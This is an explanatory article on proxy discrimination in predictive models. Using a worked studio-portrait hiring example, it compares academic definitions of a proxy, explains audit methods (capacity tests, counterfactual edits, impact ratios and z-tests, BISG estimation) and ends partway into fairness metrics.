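# Proxy discrimination in predictive models that use appearance, photographs and descriptions

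## What a proxy is and how a model comes to rely on one

Proxy discrimination occurs when a decision disadvantages a group through other information that correlates with membership of the group. The classic case is redlining. After US state and federal laws began to forbid banks and insurers to discriminate by race in the mid-twentieth century, many firms refused to serve districts where most residents were African American. The firms gave other reasons in public, but in many cases they used the address because it indicated race, according to *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020). A predictive model can do something similar without anyone intending it, and often without anyone noticing.

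Most such models use supervised learning. A developer collects past cases, each with features (the inputs, such as an applicant's schooling or photograph) and a label (the outcome to predict, such as whether a manager hired the applicant). A learning algorithm fits a rule that predicts the label from the features, and the developer then applies the rule to new cases whose labels are not yet known.

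A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or disability, that the law or a policy forbids using as the basis for a decision. Which attributes are protected depends on the setting. For example, US federal law bars health insurers from using genetic test results, while the rules for life insurers vary by state. An irrelevant attribute is a characteristic that has no bearing on the outcome being predicted, whether or not the law protects it. For nearly any job, the colour of the wall behind an applicant's head is irrelevant.

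Disparate treatment (direct discrimination in Europe) means deciding by a protected attribute, or by something the law treats as equivalent to it. An employer who turns people down for being over fifty does this. Disparate impact (roughly, indirect discrimination in Europe) means applying a neutral-looking rule that disadvantages one group much more than another. It requires no bad intent, and a US firm can sometimes defend the rule by showing a business need for it.

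### How the information gets in

A proxy is a feature, or a combination of features, that carries information about another attribute and can stand in for it. A simple proxy is a single feature, such as a zip code in a segregated city or a first name on a CV. A complex proxy combines many features that each reveal very little. A person's browsing history can be a complex proxy, and so can a photograph. One pixel reveals almost nothing about the sitter, but all the pixels together may show age, sex, dress and the kind of room. A developer can delete a zip code from a table, but cannot remove information about sex from a photograph by deleting a particular pixel.

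Computer scientists call the underlying condition redundant encoding, meaning that the data hold the protected attribute a second time, spread over other features. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, points out that accurate decisions will often require factors correlated with a forbidden one. This is partly because protected attributes are themselves informative. The legal scholar Hellman (2025), in *Why the Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, argues that race and sex are relevant in a purely statistical sense, because they help to predict many of the outcomes that lenders and employers care about. Hellman is responding to courts, which sometimes say that race and sex are irrelevant to whether somebody will repay a loan or succeed at a job.

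Other features reveal a protected attribute much more fully in some datasets than in others. According to *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?* (2023), the claim that a model can recover race with near certainty as the number of features grows is common in theory but has little evidence behind it. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) trained a separate classifier on seven datasets to predict the protected attribute from everything else. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the score for sex was 0.93 in Adult, a widely used dataset for predicting high incomes, and nearly 1 in a set of chest X-rays. The score for ethnicity was only 0.68 in Folktables, a dataset for predicting employment.

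Redundant encoding only makes a proxy available. A model comes to rely on the proxy if it helps predict the labels, which may record past prejudice. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, gave the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission the example of an employer who had consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges and historically Black colleges. A model trained on those decisions learns to rate degrees from those colleges lower. If supervisors have underrated their disabled staff, the records will show disabled staff performing worse, and the model will treat those records as accurate because it has no other source to check them against.

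A learning algorithm does not distinguish between acceptable and unacceptable correlations. A traditional statistician starts with a hypothesis about what might cause the outcome. According to Prince and Schwarcz, machine learning skips that step and tests whatever is in the data, so a developer who removes the obvious proxies usually gets a model that relies on less obvious ones.

A model that never receives the protected attribute can reproduce prejudice in its training labels only to the extent that its other features identify the group. Ceccon and colleagues also ran an experiment that shows this. In the training data, they switched some of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels to unfavourable, then trained models without the protected attribute and scored them on untouched data. Among people who truly have the favourable label, they measured the gap between the groups in the share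 to whom the model gives it. In Adult, the gap between men and women was 0.08 with the original labels, 0.21 when a fifth of the favourable labels were switched, and 0.55 when all of them were. In Folktables, where the other features predict ethnicity poorly, switching every favourable label raised the gap only from 0.05 to 0.09. Datasets differ in many ways, so this comparison alone would not settle much, but switching labels also had less and less effect as the researchers removed, one at a time, the features that best revealed the group within a single dataset.

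Clean labels do not make the problem go away. Evolv, a company that predicted staff turnover for employers, found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors. The company dropped it all the same, knowing that in segregated cities distance could be closely tied to race. Nothing suggests that its records were wrong. Prince and Schwarcz sort cases of this kind by why the protected attribute is informative in the first place:

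- Sometimes it causes the outcome. The gene for Huntington's disease all but guarantees the illness, and an insurer's model without the test result could draw on visits to a support group's website.
- Sometimes it tracks a cause that is hard to measure. Young women tend to drive more carefully than young men, and insurers have had little direct data on care.
- Sometimes it tracks a cause that is easy to measure but missing from the data. If a job calls for height, a model without heights might infer sex from an applicant's Netflix viewing, and height from sex.

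When a job requires height, adding height data would help, because a model that has it gains nothing from inferring sex. Data from sensors in cars may likewise remove the need to infer sex when predicting how someone drives. But there is no substitute for information about the Huntington's gene, and each added feature could help a model reconstruct the test result.

### The studio portraits

An invented case makes the mechanism easy to follow. A firm has 1,000 applicants, 500 from group A and 500 from group B, and the two groups are equally able. Each applicant sends a picture. Studio portraits accompany 80% of A's applications and 30% of B's; the rest are snapshots. The kind of picture has nothing to do with ability, but past managers favoured studio portraits, and the firm trains a model on their decisions. The model never sees the group. It selects everyone with a studio portrait:

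| | Studio portrait (selected) | Snapshot (rejected) | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| Group B | 150 | 350 | 30% |

If the firm had drawn 550 names at random, it would have expected 275 from each group. Using the portraits moved 125 places from B to A. A routine accuracy check would not reveal this, because it would compare the model's choices with those of the managers who liked the portraits.

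Suppose now that the file did contain a column for the group, and that a worried developer deletes it. The managers looked only at the picture, so among applicants with the same kind of picture, A's and B's had the same chance. In symbols, with Y for a past hire, S for the kind of picture and G for the group:

Pr(Y = 1 | S, G) = Pr(Y = 1 | S)

Once the model has S, G adds nothing to its predictions. The best rule is the same with or without the G column, and it selects the same 550 people. Deleting the column, which researchers call "blindness" or "fairness through unawareness", changes no decision in this case.

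Suppose instead that the managers did not care about pictures but preferred group A, hiring 60% of its applicants and 20% of B's from a pool with the same mix of portraits. Studio portraits now predict hiring only because more of A's applicants send them. Of every 550 past applicants with a studio portrait, the managers hired 270 (60% of 400 plus 20% of 150), or 49%. Of every 450 with a snapshot, they hired 130, or 29%. A model without the group column ranks the studio portraits first and, with 550 places to fill, picks the same people as before. In this case, deleting the column does change who is picked. With the column, the model would have taken all 500 applicants from A and 50 from B, a gap of 90 percentage points between the groups' selection rates. Without it, the model takes 400 from A and 150 from B, a gap of 50 points.

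### Tschantz's elements

Whether the studio portrait is a proxy for the group, and whether this is proxy discrimination, depends on which of the literature's several definitions is used. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) breaks these definitions down into seven recurring elements. Four are relations between two of three things: the feature, the attribute it might stand in for (the "target") and the model's output. The other three are second-order, meaning that one relation brings about another.

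| Element | What it means | In the portrait example |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | The feature predicts the target | Guessing "A" for studio portraits and "B" for snapshots is right for 750 of 1,000 |
| Proxy use | The feature affects the output | Swapping an applicant's picture reverses the decision |
| Target unused | The model does not use the target | The model has no group column |
| Bottom-line impact | The output is associated with the target | The model selects 80% of A and 30% of B |
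| Consequential use | The use of the feature produces the impact | If all 1,000 send the same kind of picture, the gap disappears |
| Capacity-induced use | The model uses the feature because it predicts the target | Only if the managers preferred group A |
| Substitution | The model uses the feature because the target is missing | Only if the managers preferred group A |

The second-order relations need their own rows because two facts can both be true but unrelated. For example, a model might use a proxy slightly, while some other feature causes it to treat two groups very differently.

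Capacity-induced use and substitution usually occur together, but Tschantz shows that capacity-induced use can occur without substitution. Some algorithms, such as ridge regression, spread weight over every feature correlated with the label. Given both the group and the portrait, such an algorithm would use both, and it would use the portrait because of its link with the group. This use of the portrait is capacity-induced, but it is not substitution, because removing the group did not cause it.

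### Where the definitions disagree

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, combine capacity with use. They inspect the model's program for an intermediate result that is strongly associated with the protected attribute and also influences the output. The association has to run both ways. A perfect proxy lets one compute the attribute from the proxy and the proxy from the attribute, with certainty:

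Pr(Z = f(X)) = Pr(g(Z) = X) = 1

where Z is the attribute, X the proxy, and f and g any two functions. In practice they relax this to a matter of degree. The studio portrait meets it partway, with a correlation of about 0.5 between portrait and group.

The two-way requirement is useful for photographs because it identifies the proxy as the narrower feature that the model computes from the image file, "studio or snapshot", rather than the file itself. The whole file may well predict the group, but nobody could predict the whole file from the group. Datta and colleagues wanted this requirement because, given enough features, the inputs taken together will predict almost any protected attribute, so a ban on one-way association would rule out most machine-learned models. However, their method needs access to the model's internals, and it leaves people to judge whether a given proxy use is acceptable.

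Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, start from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. For them a proxy is something that the protected attribute influences, directly or through other variables, and that the analyst decides to label as a proxy. If a path runs from the attribute through the proxy to the prediction, they speak of potential proxy discrimination. Actual proxy discrimination requires that intervening on the proxy changes the prediction. A predictor R is free of it if, for any two values p and p′ of the proxy P,

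Pr(R | do(P = p)) = Pr(R | do(P = p′))

where "do" means setting the value by hand, as in an experiment, and letting everything downstream adjust. The portrait model fails as badly as a model can. Give everybody a studio portrait and it selects all 1,000; give everybody a snapshot and it selects none.

Their framework also shows why deleting the proxy itself can fail. Suppose the model scores applicants on the kind of picture, P, and on a rating X of how polished the application looks. A studio portrait raises the rating by β. The score is

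R = λ₁P + λ₂X

and changing the picture by one unit moves it by λ₁ + λ₂β. Deleting P from the model sets λ₁ to zero, which leaves λ₂β: the portrait still counts, through the rating. To cancel its influence the developer has to keep P in the model and set λ₁ = −λ₂β. Deletion is enough only when the proxy affects none of the other features. The cancellation is only as good as the causal graph behind it, though, and it removes only what flows through the portrait. If group membership also affects the rating by some other route, Kilbertus and colleagues allow that under this definition, and the selection rates may still differ.

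For Prince and Schwarcz, a practice with a disparate impact is proxy discrimination only if its usefulness to the firm comes at least partly from that impact. In their example, a life insurer's model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to tests for BRCA variants, which are highly predictive of certain cancers. Membership predicts claims because it is correlated with genetic risk. If the model included genetic risk directly, membership would probably stop predicting claims, so the insurer is using membership as a proxy for genes. Adding race instead would leave membership as predictive as before. African American customers pay more, but under this definition that is disparate impact, not proxy discrimination by race. In Tschantz's terms, the definition amounts to capacity-induced use.

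The three definitions can lead to different conclusions about the portraits. If the managers preferred group A, the model can count as proxy discrimination under all three, although Kilbertus and colleagues' definition also requires that group membership influence which picture people send. If the managers liked studio portraits for their own sake, the model is not proxy discrimination under Prince and Schwarcz's test, because portraits still predict hiring when the group is included in the model, so their usefulness does not depend on the group. The same 550 people get the jobs in both cases. An auditor cannot tell from the finished model alone which case produced it, and would need the old hiring records with the groups marked.

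Definitions of a proxy also differ on whether the group must influence the proxy. Suppose A and B are speakers of two languages, and growing up in a city makes people more likely both to speak the first and to live near a photographer's studio. The counts stay the same, but the group no longer influences the picture, because a city upbringing influences both. The portrait is then a proxy under the definition that Datta and colleagues use, but not under Kilbertus and colleagues' definition. Tschantz objects to the causal requirement with a similar example, in which an employer who wants to avoid staff with high medical costs asks applicants whether they would gather shopping carts. Good health contributes to both willingness to gather carts and low medical bills, and neither causes the other, but most people would still call the question a proxy.

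In a last variant, the model uses the proxy but selects both groups at the same rate. Datta and colleagues describe a bank that favours white districts and hides this by also offering loans to people who are unlikely to want one. In the portrait example, suppose that half of the applicants in every cell of the table tick a box saying that they can start at once. The model selects people with studio portraits who ticked the box and people with snapshots who did not. Group A gets 200 places through studio portraits and 50 through snapshots, while group B gets 75 and 175, so each group gets 250 and the selection rates are equal. Datta and colleagues would still find proxy use, because the model works out whether each picture is a studio portrait or a snapshot and uses the result in its decision. Kilbertus and colleagues' equation finds none, because 500 people would be selected whether everyone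 had a studio portrait or everyone had a snapshot, though not the same 500. An audit of selection rates would pass this model too, even though switching between a studio portrait and a snapshot reverses the decision for every applicant.

### If almost everything is a proxy

All of these definitions rest on capacity in some form, and nearly every feature has some capacity. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the *California Law Review*, observes that nearly every input to an algorithm can be correlated with race in some way, and that programmers have no agreed definition of a racial proxy. Tschantz raises the same problem with his own framework. A feature's correlation with the target changes with the population. It might be absent in the world as a whole, strong in the United States, absent in Georgia and strong in Atlanta. The correlation also depends on which other features are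 known. The language somebody speaks at home is a much better predictor of whether they are an immigrant when the country is known. Because there are so many ways to measure capacity, an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and find one that makes nearly any feature count as a proxy.

Setting a minimum correlation does not solve this. A genetic test for the sickle-cell allele is correlated with race, possibly strongly, but a doctor who uses it to predict sickle-cell anaemia uses it as evidence about the disease. Tschantz thinks it odd to call the test a proxy for race, however strong the correlation. The two-way test is not enough either. In a gym with separate locker rooms for men and women, the room a person uses and the person's sex predict each other, so the room counts as a proxy for sex even in a model that only predicts which exit the person will take.

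He treats proxy discrimination as a matter of degree and offers no cut-off. The term fits better when more of the elements hold, when they hold more strongly, and when the attribute and the decision are more sensitive. He would have auditors start with the features that have the most capacity, or that show other elements besides capacity. In his view, research that tries to define proxy discrimination exactly and then eliminate it will either settle on an artificially narrow definition or forbid almost all classification. He would keep the phrase as a name for a cluster of related worries.

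This approach is useful in clear cases. Suppose 52% of group A and 48% of group B write their applications in a serif typeface. The typeface has capacity, since it allows a guess at the group that is right 520 times in 1,000. A model that selected on it alone would produce selection rates of 52% and 48%. The portraits are clearly the greater concern, even without a threshold. The approach helps much less with intermediate cases such as Evolv's commuting distance, which predicts both the outcome and the protected attribute well. Barocas and Selbst told the Commission that there is no obvious way to say how strong a correlation must be to cause worry, or how relevant a feature must be to justify its use despite one. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* treats where to draw these lines as a political and normative choice, and objects that programmers now often make it by intuition, without having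 to give reasons.

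## How an audit tests for a proxy

An auditor can measure a proxy's capacity (how well the feature predicts the attribute), its use (whether changing the feature changes the output) and its impact (how much the groups' results differ). Each measurement needs different data, and a model can pass one test and fail another.

US lenders have the longest experience with such tests, because fair-lending law has made them run anti-discrimination programs for decades. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 people from across that field and reports that firms' methods vary widely. Staff often judge each variable themselves and improvise a check of its correlation with a protected attribute, and some institutions keep green, yellow and red lists of variables. One complaint was that regulators offered no concrete metrics.

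### Why correlation misses small pockets

Correlation and mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, are the obvious measures of capacity. Both average over everybody in the data, so if a feature reveals the attribute for a few people and nothing about the rest, the average is low. Suppose a few applicants wear a headscarf in their photographs. Many Muslim applicants do not wear one, so the correlation between headscarves and religion may be weak. But nearly everyone who does wear one may be Muslim, in which case almost all the applicants penalized by a model that marks down headscarves will be Muslim.

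Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, found a similar pattern in the Adult income dataset. One feature records each person's relationship to the head of the household. All but one of the 19,716 husbands are male, and all but three of the 2,331 wives are female. Yet the mutual information between this feature and sex is only 0.271, on a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (interchangeable), because other values, such as "own child", reveal little about sex.

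*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) compared the measures on artificial records in which 20% of people belonged to a group. The share of members rose steadily with the value of one feature, while for another feature, members clustered in a single tenth of the records, in the middle of the range. In both cases, members made up about 83% of the most revealing tenth. The correlation with membership was 0.57 for the first feature and 0.02 for the second, because correlation measures a trend and a cluster in the middle creates none. Mutual information did better on the cluster (0.098, against 0.204 for the first feature), but it fell to 0.009 when the revealing value occurred in only 1% of records.

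### Sharma's threshold

In Sharma's "distributional proxy test", the auditor divides a feature's values into regions, such as ten equal slices of a numeric feature or one region for each category. The auditor then calculates the group's share of the people in each region and flags the feature if the highest share is at least the threshold T.

The threshold comes from Bayes' rule. Before looking at the feature, the odds that somebody belongs to the group are π/(1−π), where π is the group's share of the whole population. Learning that the person falls in a particular region multiplies those odds by the Bayes factor:

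Bayes factor = Pr(region | member) / Pr(region | non-member)

The auditor chooses B, the Bayes factor at which a feature counts as a proxy, and turns the resulting odds back into a share:

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

With B = 19, T is 95% for a group that makes up half the population and about 37% for one that makes up 3%. A fixed threshold of 95% would be much harder to reach for small groups, requiring a Bayes factor of about 614 for the 3% group but only 4.75 for a group that makes up 80%.

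In the Adult dataset, the test picks out values that mutual information ranks low. Of the 122 people who list China as their native country, 97.5% are in the dataset's Asian-Pacific Islander category, compared with 1% of those who list the United States. Yet mutual information is higher for the United States (0.035) than for China (0.008), because so many more people list it. Because the threshold is lower for small groups, the test also flags the Dominican Republic as a proxy for the race category "Other", although only about 20% of the 103 people who list that country are in the category. That is far above the category's 0.8% share of the dataset, but guessing "Other" for these people would still usually be wrong.

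The formula does not specify how large B should be. Sharma suggests calculating the Bayes factors of features that reviewers already accept, such as credit scores, and using them as reference points. That would make decisions more consistent, but it would also build existing judgements about credit scores into the review of every new feature. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, instead proposes that when two models are equally accurate, the law should prefer the one with less total proxy power. The comparison is harder when their accuracy differs, and Fagan suggests that lawmakers could develop caps on proxy power over time.

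The auditor also chooses the size of the regions. A single region containing everybody gives only the group's overall share. If each person has a separate region, the maximum is 100% as long as the data include at least one member of the group.

Sharma's test examines one feature at a time, so several features could each pass but together reveal the group. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a school that admitted only boys until a certain year. Attendance alone may reveal little about a person's sex, but attendance combined with being above a certain age reveals that the person is male. To catch such combinations, an auditor can train a classifier to predict the attribute from many features at once, as Ceccon and colleagues did. Weerts and colleagues recommend using the same type of model as the one under audit, because a simple linear check may miss patterns that a neural network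 can find. Such a classifier is also the natural way to measure a photograph's capacity to reveal the attribute.

### Adjusting a feature instead of deleting it

Developers usually delete a feature once they identify it as a proxy, which often makes the model less accurate. Sharma proposes altering the feature instead. For example, a long credit history can reveal that a borrower is older. Capping the recorded length would hide which borrowers are oldest but still separate new borrowers from established ones.

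Sharma's "feature adjuster" extends this idea to other features. It is a second model, g, that takes a person's other features and produces a correction, which the developer adds to the flagged feature:

adjusted feature = original feature + g(other features)

Training penalizes the adjuster for a high group share in the most revealing region and for large corrections. The developer sets the balance between the two penalties. Training requires data on group membership, but applying the adjuster to new people does not.

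On artificial data, every flagged feature passed the test after adjustment. Strongly predictive features kept between 68% and 90% of the accuracy that deletion would have lost. Sharma also tried the adjuster on California records from Folktables. In those records, the lowest levels of schooling were a proxy for the category "some other race alone", which covers about 12% of people overall and about 29% of those without a high-school diploma. Deleting schooling lowered the model's score from 0.896 to 0.887, where 0.5 is chance. In three settings of one version of the adjuster, the adjusted feature kept between 51% and 89% of its contribution to the score. As a control, Sharma added random noise to the feature, which lost much more accuracy for the same reduction in capacity.

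These results show that the adjuster can reduce one feature's capacity with little loss of accuracy, but schooling is an easy example. Deleting it would have reduced accuracy only slightly, and the test flagged it only because Sharma set B at 3. With B = 19, the threshold would have been about 72%. The experiments also measure only capacity and accuracy, not whether the groups' approval rates moved closer together.

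Sharma works for Upstart, an AI-based lending marketplace that funded the research and has patents pending on the methods. A lender benefits from a method that lets it keep predictive features it would otherwise have to drop. The data are synthetic or public, so other researchers can check the calculations, but no independent researcher has yet shown how the method affects real loan decisions.

### Changing the feature and running the model again

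A model may not use a feature with high capacity, because another feature may do the same job better. To test for use, an auditor changes the feature and runs the model again. A counterfactual edit is a copy of an input with one attribute changed and everything else held as constant as possible. If the model's score changes, the model uses the attribute. The evidence is strongest when the new score reverses the decision, as it does for every applicant in the studio-portrait example.

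A simpler test changes only the protected attribute, for example from "male" to "female". This detects direct use of the attribute but misses proxies, because their values stay the same. In the version of the portrait example with a group column, where the past managers looked only at the pictures, an auditor could swap all the A and B labels without changing any decision.

Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, give an example using a German credit dataset. A model rates a male applicant, Yahya, as a good credit risk. The facts that guarantee this rating include his being single and wanting to buy a car, but not his sex. Changing his sex in the file would therefore not change the decision, so a flip test would find no bias. But the dataset contains no single women who want credit for a car, so the explanation for Yahya's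 rating can apply only to men.

They also prove, more generally, that when the data contain a proxy, two models can make the same decision about every person in the data even though one fails the flip test and the other passes. For instance, one model could approve single men who want a car and the other could approve anyone single who wants a car. They approve the same people in this dataset because it contains no single women. Only the first changes its decision when the auditor turns a single man into a single woman. The example depends on this gap in the dataset. Single women do buy cars, and if some of them applied, the two models would make different decisions about them.

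Even when the auditor changes the proxy itself, such as an applicant's picture, the result depends on whether the features it influences also change. For example, the picture may affect a rating of how polished the application looks. The test measures only the picture's direct effect if the auditor keeps the old rating, and its total effect if the auditor recalculates the rating. Tschantz shows that either effect can be zero when the other is not.

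An audit's result can also depend on how the auditor treats randomness in the model. Suppose a model tosses a coin for each applicant, selecting those who sent studio portraits on heads and those who sent snapshots on tails. Every applicant has a 50% chance of selection whichever picture they send, but for any given toss, swapping the picture reverses the decision. An auditor who compares average results over many runs won't detect that the model uses the picture, while one who holds the toss fixed and swaps the picture will detect it every time. Tschantz connects the first comparison with fairness between groups and the second with fairness to individuals.

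Counterfactual edits are easy to make in a table but much harder in a photograph. Weerts and colleagues give the example of skin colour, which certain combinations of pixels reveal. An auditor cannot change those pixels without deciding what counts as a change of skin colour and what must stay the same. Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a prediction, do not solve this, because a highlighted cheek could mean that the model responds to skin colour or to something else about the cheek. In a CV, an auditor can easily remove the word "women's", but not a writing style that hints at the writer's sex.

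Some critics argue that an experimenter cannot change a person's race while keeping the person's history the same. Lightening the skin in a photograph can show that a model responds to skin tone, but it does not measure all of race's effects on an applicant's chances, including its effects on earlier schooling and work. This objection does not apply to edits to the wall behind the applicant.

### The impact ratio and the z-test

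An impact test needs only each person's group and the decision they received. The auditor first works out each group's selection rate, the share of the group that receives the favourable decision, then divides it by the highest selection rate of any group to get the group's impact ratio. Under the US "four-fifths rule", a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of disparate impact. Some audits, including *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), instead divide by the rate of a group chosen in advance as privileged.

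The ratio alone can mislead when there are few applicants, so auditors also check whether chance could explain the gap. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, use a two-proportion z-test. With selection rates s₁ and s₂ and group sizes n₁ and n₂, where group 1 is the most selected, the formulas are:

p = (s₁n₁ + s₂n₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

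Here p is the selection rate of the two groups combined. A z of at least 1.96 is the usual standard for statistical significance. Bommasani and colleagues count a disparity as adverse impact only if it meets both conditions.

Each condition makes up for a weakness in the other. If a firm selects five of ten applicants from one group and three of ten from another, the ratio is 0.6, but z is only 0.9, so the gap could easily be chance. With the same rates and 500 applicants in each group, z is 6.5. In a very large pool, even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant. Selection rates of 50% and 49% with 50,000 applicants in each group give a z of 3.2, but the ratio is 0.98.

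The auditor also has to choose which decisions to pool. If a vendor's models recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, the overall selection rates for men and women could still match. Bommasani and colleagues therefore test each job separately. In their data on one vendor, every group's pooled ratio was above 0.8, although some jobs showed adverse impact.

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978, whose legal standing is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of employment law. The opinion does not have the force of law, and employers can still be liable for disparate impact, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission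 also plans to rescind its part of the guidelines. The National Law Review reported that the commission's agenda projected final action in November 2026, effective January 2027. The 0.8 threshold was always a convention, and an auditor can still calculate the ratio whatever happens to the rule.

### When the tests disagree

In the studio-portrait example, 70% of group B and 20% of group A send snapshots. A snapshot therefore has a Bayes factor of 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 for membership of B. Of the 450 people who send one, 350 belong to B, or 78%. At B = 19 the threshold is 95%, so the feature easily passes Sharma's test. But the model fails the impact test, because it selects 30% of group B and 80% of group A, which gives an impact ratio of 0.375 and a z of about 16.

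The tests give different results because a feature can put a group at a disadvantage without reliably identifying its members. The kind of picture only moderately predicts group membership, but it determines the outcome of every application. A firm whose only test was screening its features at B = 19 would approve this model.

Conversely, a model can pass the impact test while using a proxy. Suppose that 50 of the 500 applicants in group B wear a club badge in their pictures, and nobody in group A does. A model rejects everyone with a badge and selects half of the other applicants in each group. It selects 45% of B and 50% of A, which gives an impact ratio of 0.9 and a z of 1.6, so it passes both parts of the impact test. The capacity test flags the badge because everyone who wears one belongs to B. Editing out the badges would show that the model uses them.

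An audit therefore needs the impact test even when the capacity score is low, and the other two tests even when selection rates are similar. Lowering B would catch more features like the portraits, but also flag many that have little effect on the model's decisions.

### When nobody recorded the group

The capacity test and the impact test require knowing each person's group, which many organisations do not record. US lenders often estimate race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses a person's surname and address to calculate the probability that they belong to each group. Another version also uses the first name.

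These probabilities blur the difference between groups. Suppose the method gives every member of a group a probability of 0.9 and everyone else 0.1, and the group makes up half the population. In a region where 95% of people are members, the average estimate is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. The region just meets the 95% threshold, but its estimate falls well short. Sharma's remedy is to lower the threshold to 86% to match. To measure how far the estimates are off, the auditor needs a sample of people whose groups are known.

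The same blurring affects the impact ratio. If an auditor used those probabilities as weights in the studio-portrait example, the selection rates would appear to be 35% and 75% instead of 30% and 80%, and the ratio would rise from 0.375 to 0.47.

Both calculations assume that, within each group, the errors are unrelated to the feature or decision being tested. This assumption fails when an auditor uses BISG to test whether zip code is a proxy for race, because BISG uses the address. It can also fail for the impact ratio. If members of a minority who live in mostly white districts are both harder to identify and more likely to get loans, the estimates could exaggerate the gap instead of shrinking it.

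Bommasani and colleagues used only the race that applicants reported, instead of estimating it. This left out about 62% of applicants, who either gave no race or did not belong to one of the four groups in the study. The researchers expect the missing data to hide some adverse impact, partly because many jobs had too few applicants with a recorded race to test.

### Small groups and many comparisons

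Small samples produce extreme results by chance. If only two people have a feature and both belong to the same group, the observed share is 100%, but this is very weak evidence. Sharma recommends comparing the threshold with a cautious lower estimate of the share instead of the observed share. This can change the result even in a fairly large sample. In the studio-portrait example, 78% of those who send snapshots belong to B, which is above the 75% threshold for B = 3. With 450 snapshots, the lower estimate is about 74%, so the feature passes.

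Auditors also set minimum group sizes. Sharma leaves out values with fewer than 30 people in the Adult analysis, and Bommasani and colleagues leave out jobs with fewer than 30 applicants who reported their race. These limits prevent some false alarms but leave the smallest groups untested. All 23 people in Adult who list Laos as their native country are in the Asian-Pacific Islander category. Even the lower estimate of that share is above the threshold, but Laos is not listed as a proxy because the group is too small.

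Running many tests also produces false alarms. An auditor who tests 1,000 fair jobs at the 5% level should expect about 50 significant results. Bommasani and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which keeps the expected share of false alarms among flagged results below a chosen level, here 5%. The auditor ranks the results from least to most compatible with chance and applies a stricter standard when few are hard to explain by chance. In their data, the correction reduced the share of jobs flagged for adverse impact against Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.6%. They note that the uncorrected figure may matter just as much for enforcement, because a regulator can choose to investigate a particular employer.

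The problem is worse in a search for proxies. Weerts and colleagues point out that the number of possible tests grows exponentially once an auditor considers several attributes, combinations of features and subgroups. One safeguard is to search for proxies in half of the data and test the candidates on the other half.

### What each level of access permits

How much an auditor can test also depends on what the developer provides:

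| What the auditor has | What it permits | In the portrait example |
|---|---|---|
| The ability to run the model | Counterfactual edits | Swapping the pictures reverses every decision |
| Past applications and decisions, with groups marked | Capacity and impact tests | The impact ratio is 0.375 |
| The model file | Inspection of the model's internal calculations | The auditor may find the step that separates studio portraits from snapshots |
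| The training data, with groups marked | A check of what the model learned from | The auditor can tell whether past managers preferred portraits or group A |

Auditors who can see only a model's outputs have black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an audit needs at least this much access. Unlike a developer's description, black-box access provides direct evidence about the system, works for any type of model and lets the auditor try new inputs as often as necessary.

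*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that rigorous audits need more than the ability to query a model. With the model file, an auditor can examine internal calculations and search more efficiently for inputs that cause failures. Documents, training data and the developer's own test results help the auditor decide what to look for. This matters for proxies because an auditor limited to queries has to guess which feature to change. An auditor who never thinks to vary the kind of picture could edit names and ages thousands of times without finding anything wrong with the portrait model.

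## Fairness measures and how to choose among them

The impact ratio compares how often a model selects members of each group, whether or not it selects the right people. Other fairness measures also use the true outcomes, so they can show which group the model's mistakes affect more. A model often passes one measure and fails another, and for some pairs of measures no useful model could pass both.

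### The confusion matrix

Suppose a firm offers places on a training course, and a model predicts which applicants would complete it. A "positive" is someone who truly has the predicted condition, here someone who would complete the course. The word does not imply that the condition is good: for a fraud model, the positives are the people who committed fraud. Comparing predictions with true outcomes puts each person in one of four cells:

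| | Model selects | Model rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Would complete | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| Would not complete | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

Most fairness measures use rates that come from these counts:

- The base rate, p, is the share of a group who are positives: (TP + FN) / everyone.
- The true positive rate (TPR) is TP / (TP + FN). The false negative rate (FNR) is 1 − TPR.
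- The false positive rate (FPR) is FP / (FP + TN).
- The positive predictive value (PPV) is TP / (TP + FP). The false discovery rate is 1 − PPV.

The false positive rate and the false discovery rate both count false positives, but the first divides them by the number of people who lack the condition and the second by the number of people the model selects. They are easy to mix up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, for instance, defines the false positive rate as a share of the people an algorithm selects, which is the false discovery rate.

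Say that 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, and that 50% of group A and 20% of group B would complete the course. In both groups, the model selects 80% of those who would complete it and 20% of those who would not:

| | TP | FN | FP | TN | Selection rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 | 50% | 80% |
| Group B | 160 | 40 | 160 | 640 | 32% | 50% |

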